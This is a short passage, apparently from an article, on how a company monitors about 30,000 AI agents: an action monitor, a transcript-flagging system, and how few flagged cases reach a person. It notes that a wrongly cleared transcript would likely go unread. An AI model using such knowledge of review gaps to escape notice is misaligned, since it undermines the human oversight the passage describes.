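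People would also have to know when to stop. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system looked for slower problems, including ones that develop across several agents. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. If an automated reviewer wrongly cleared one of the others, probably nobody at Anthropic would read it.
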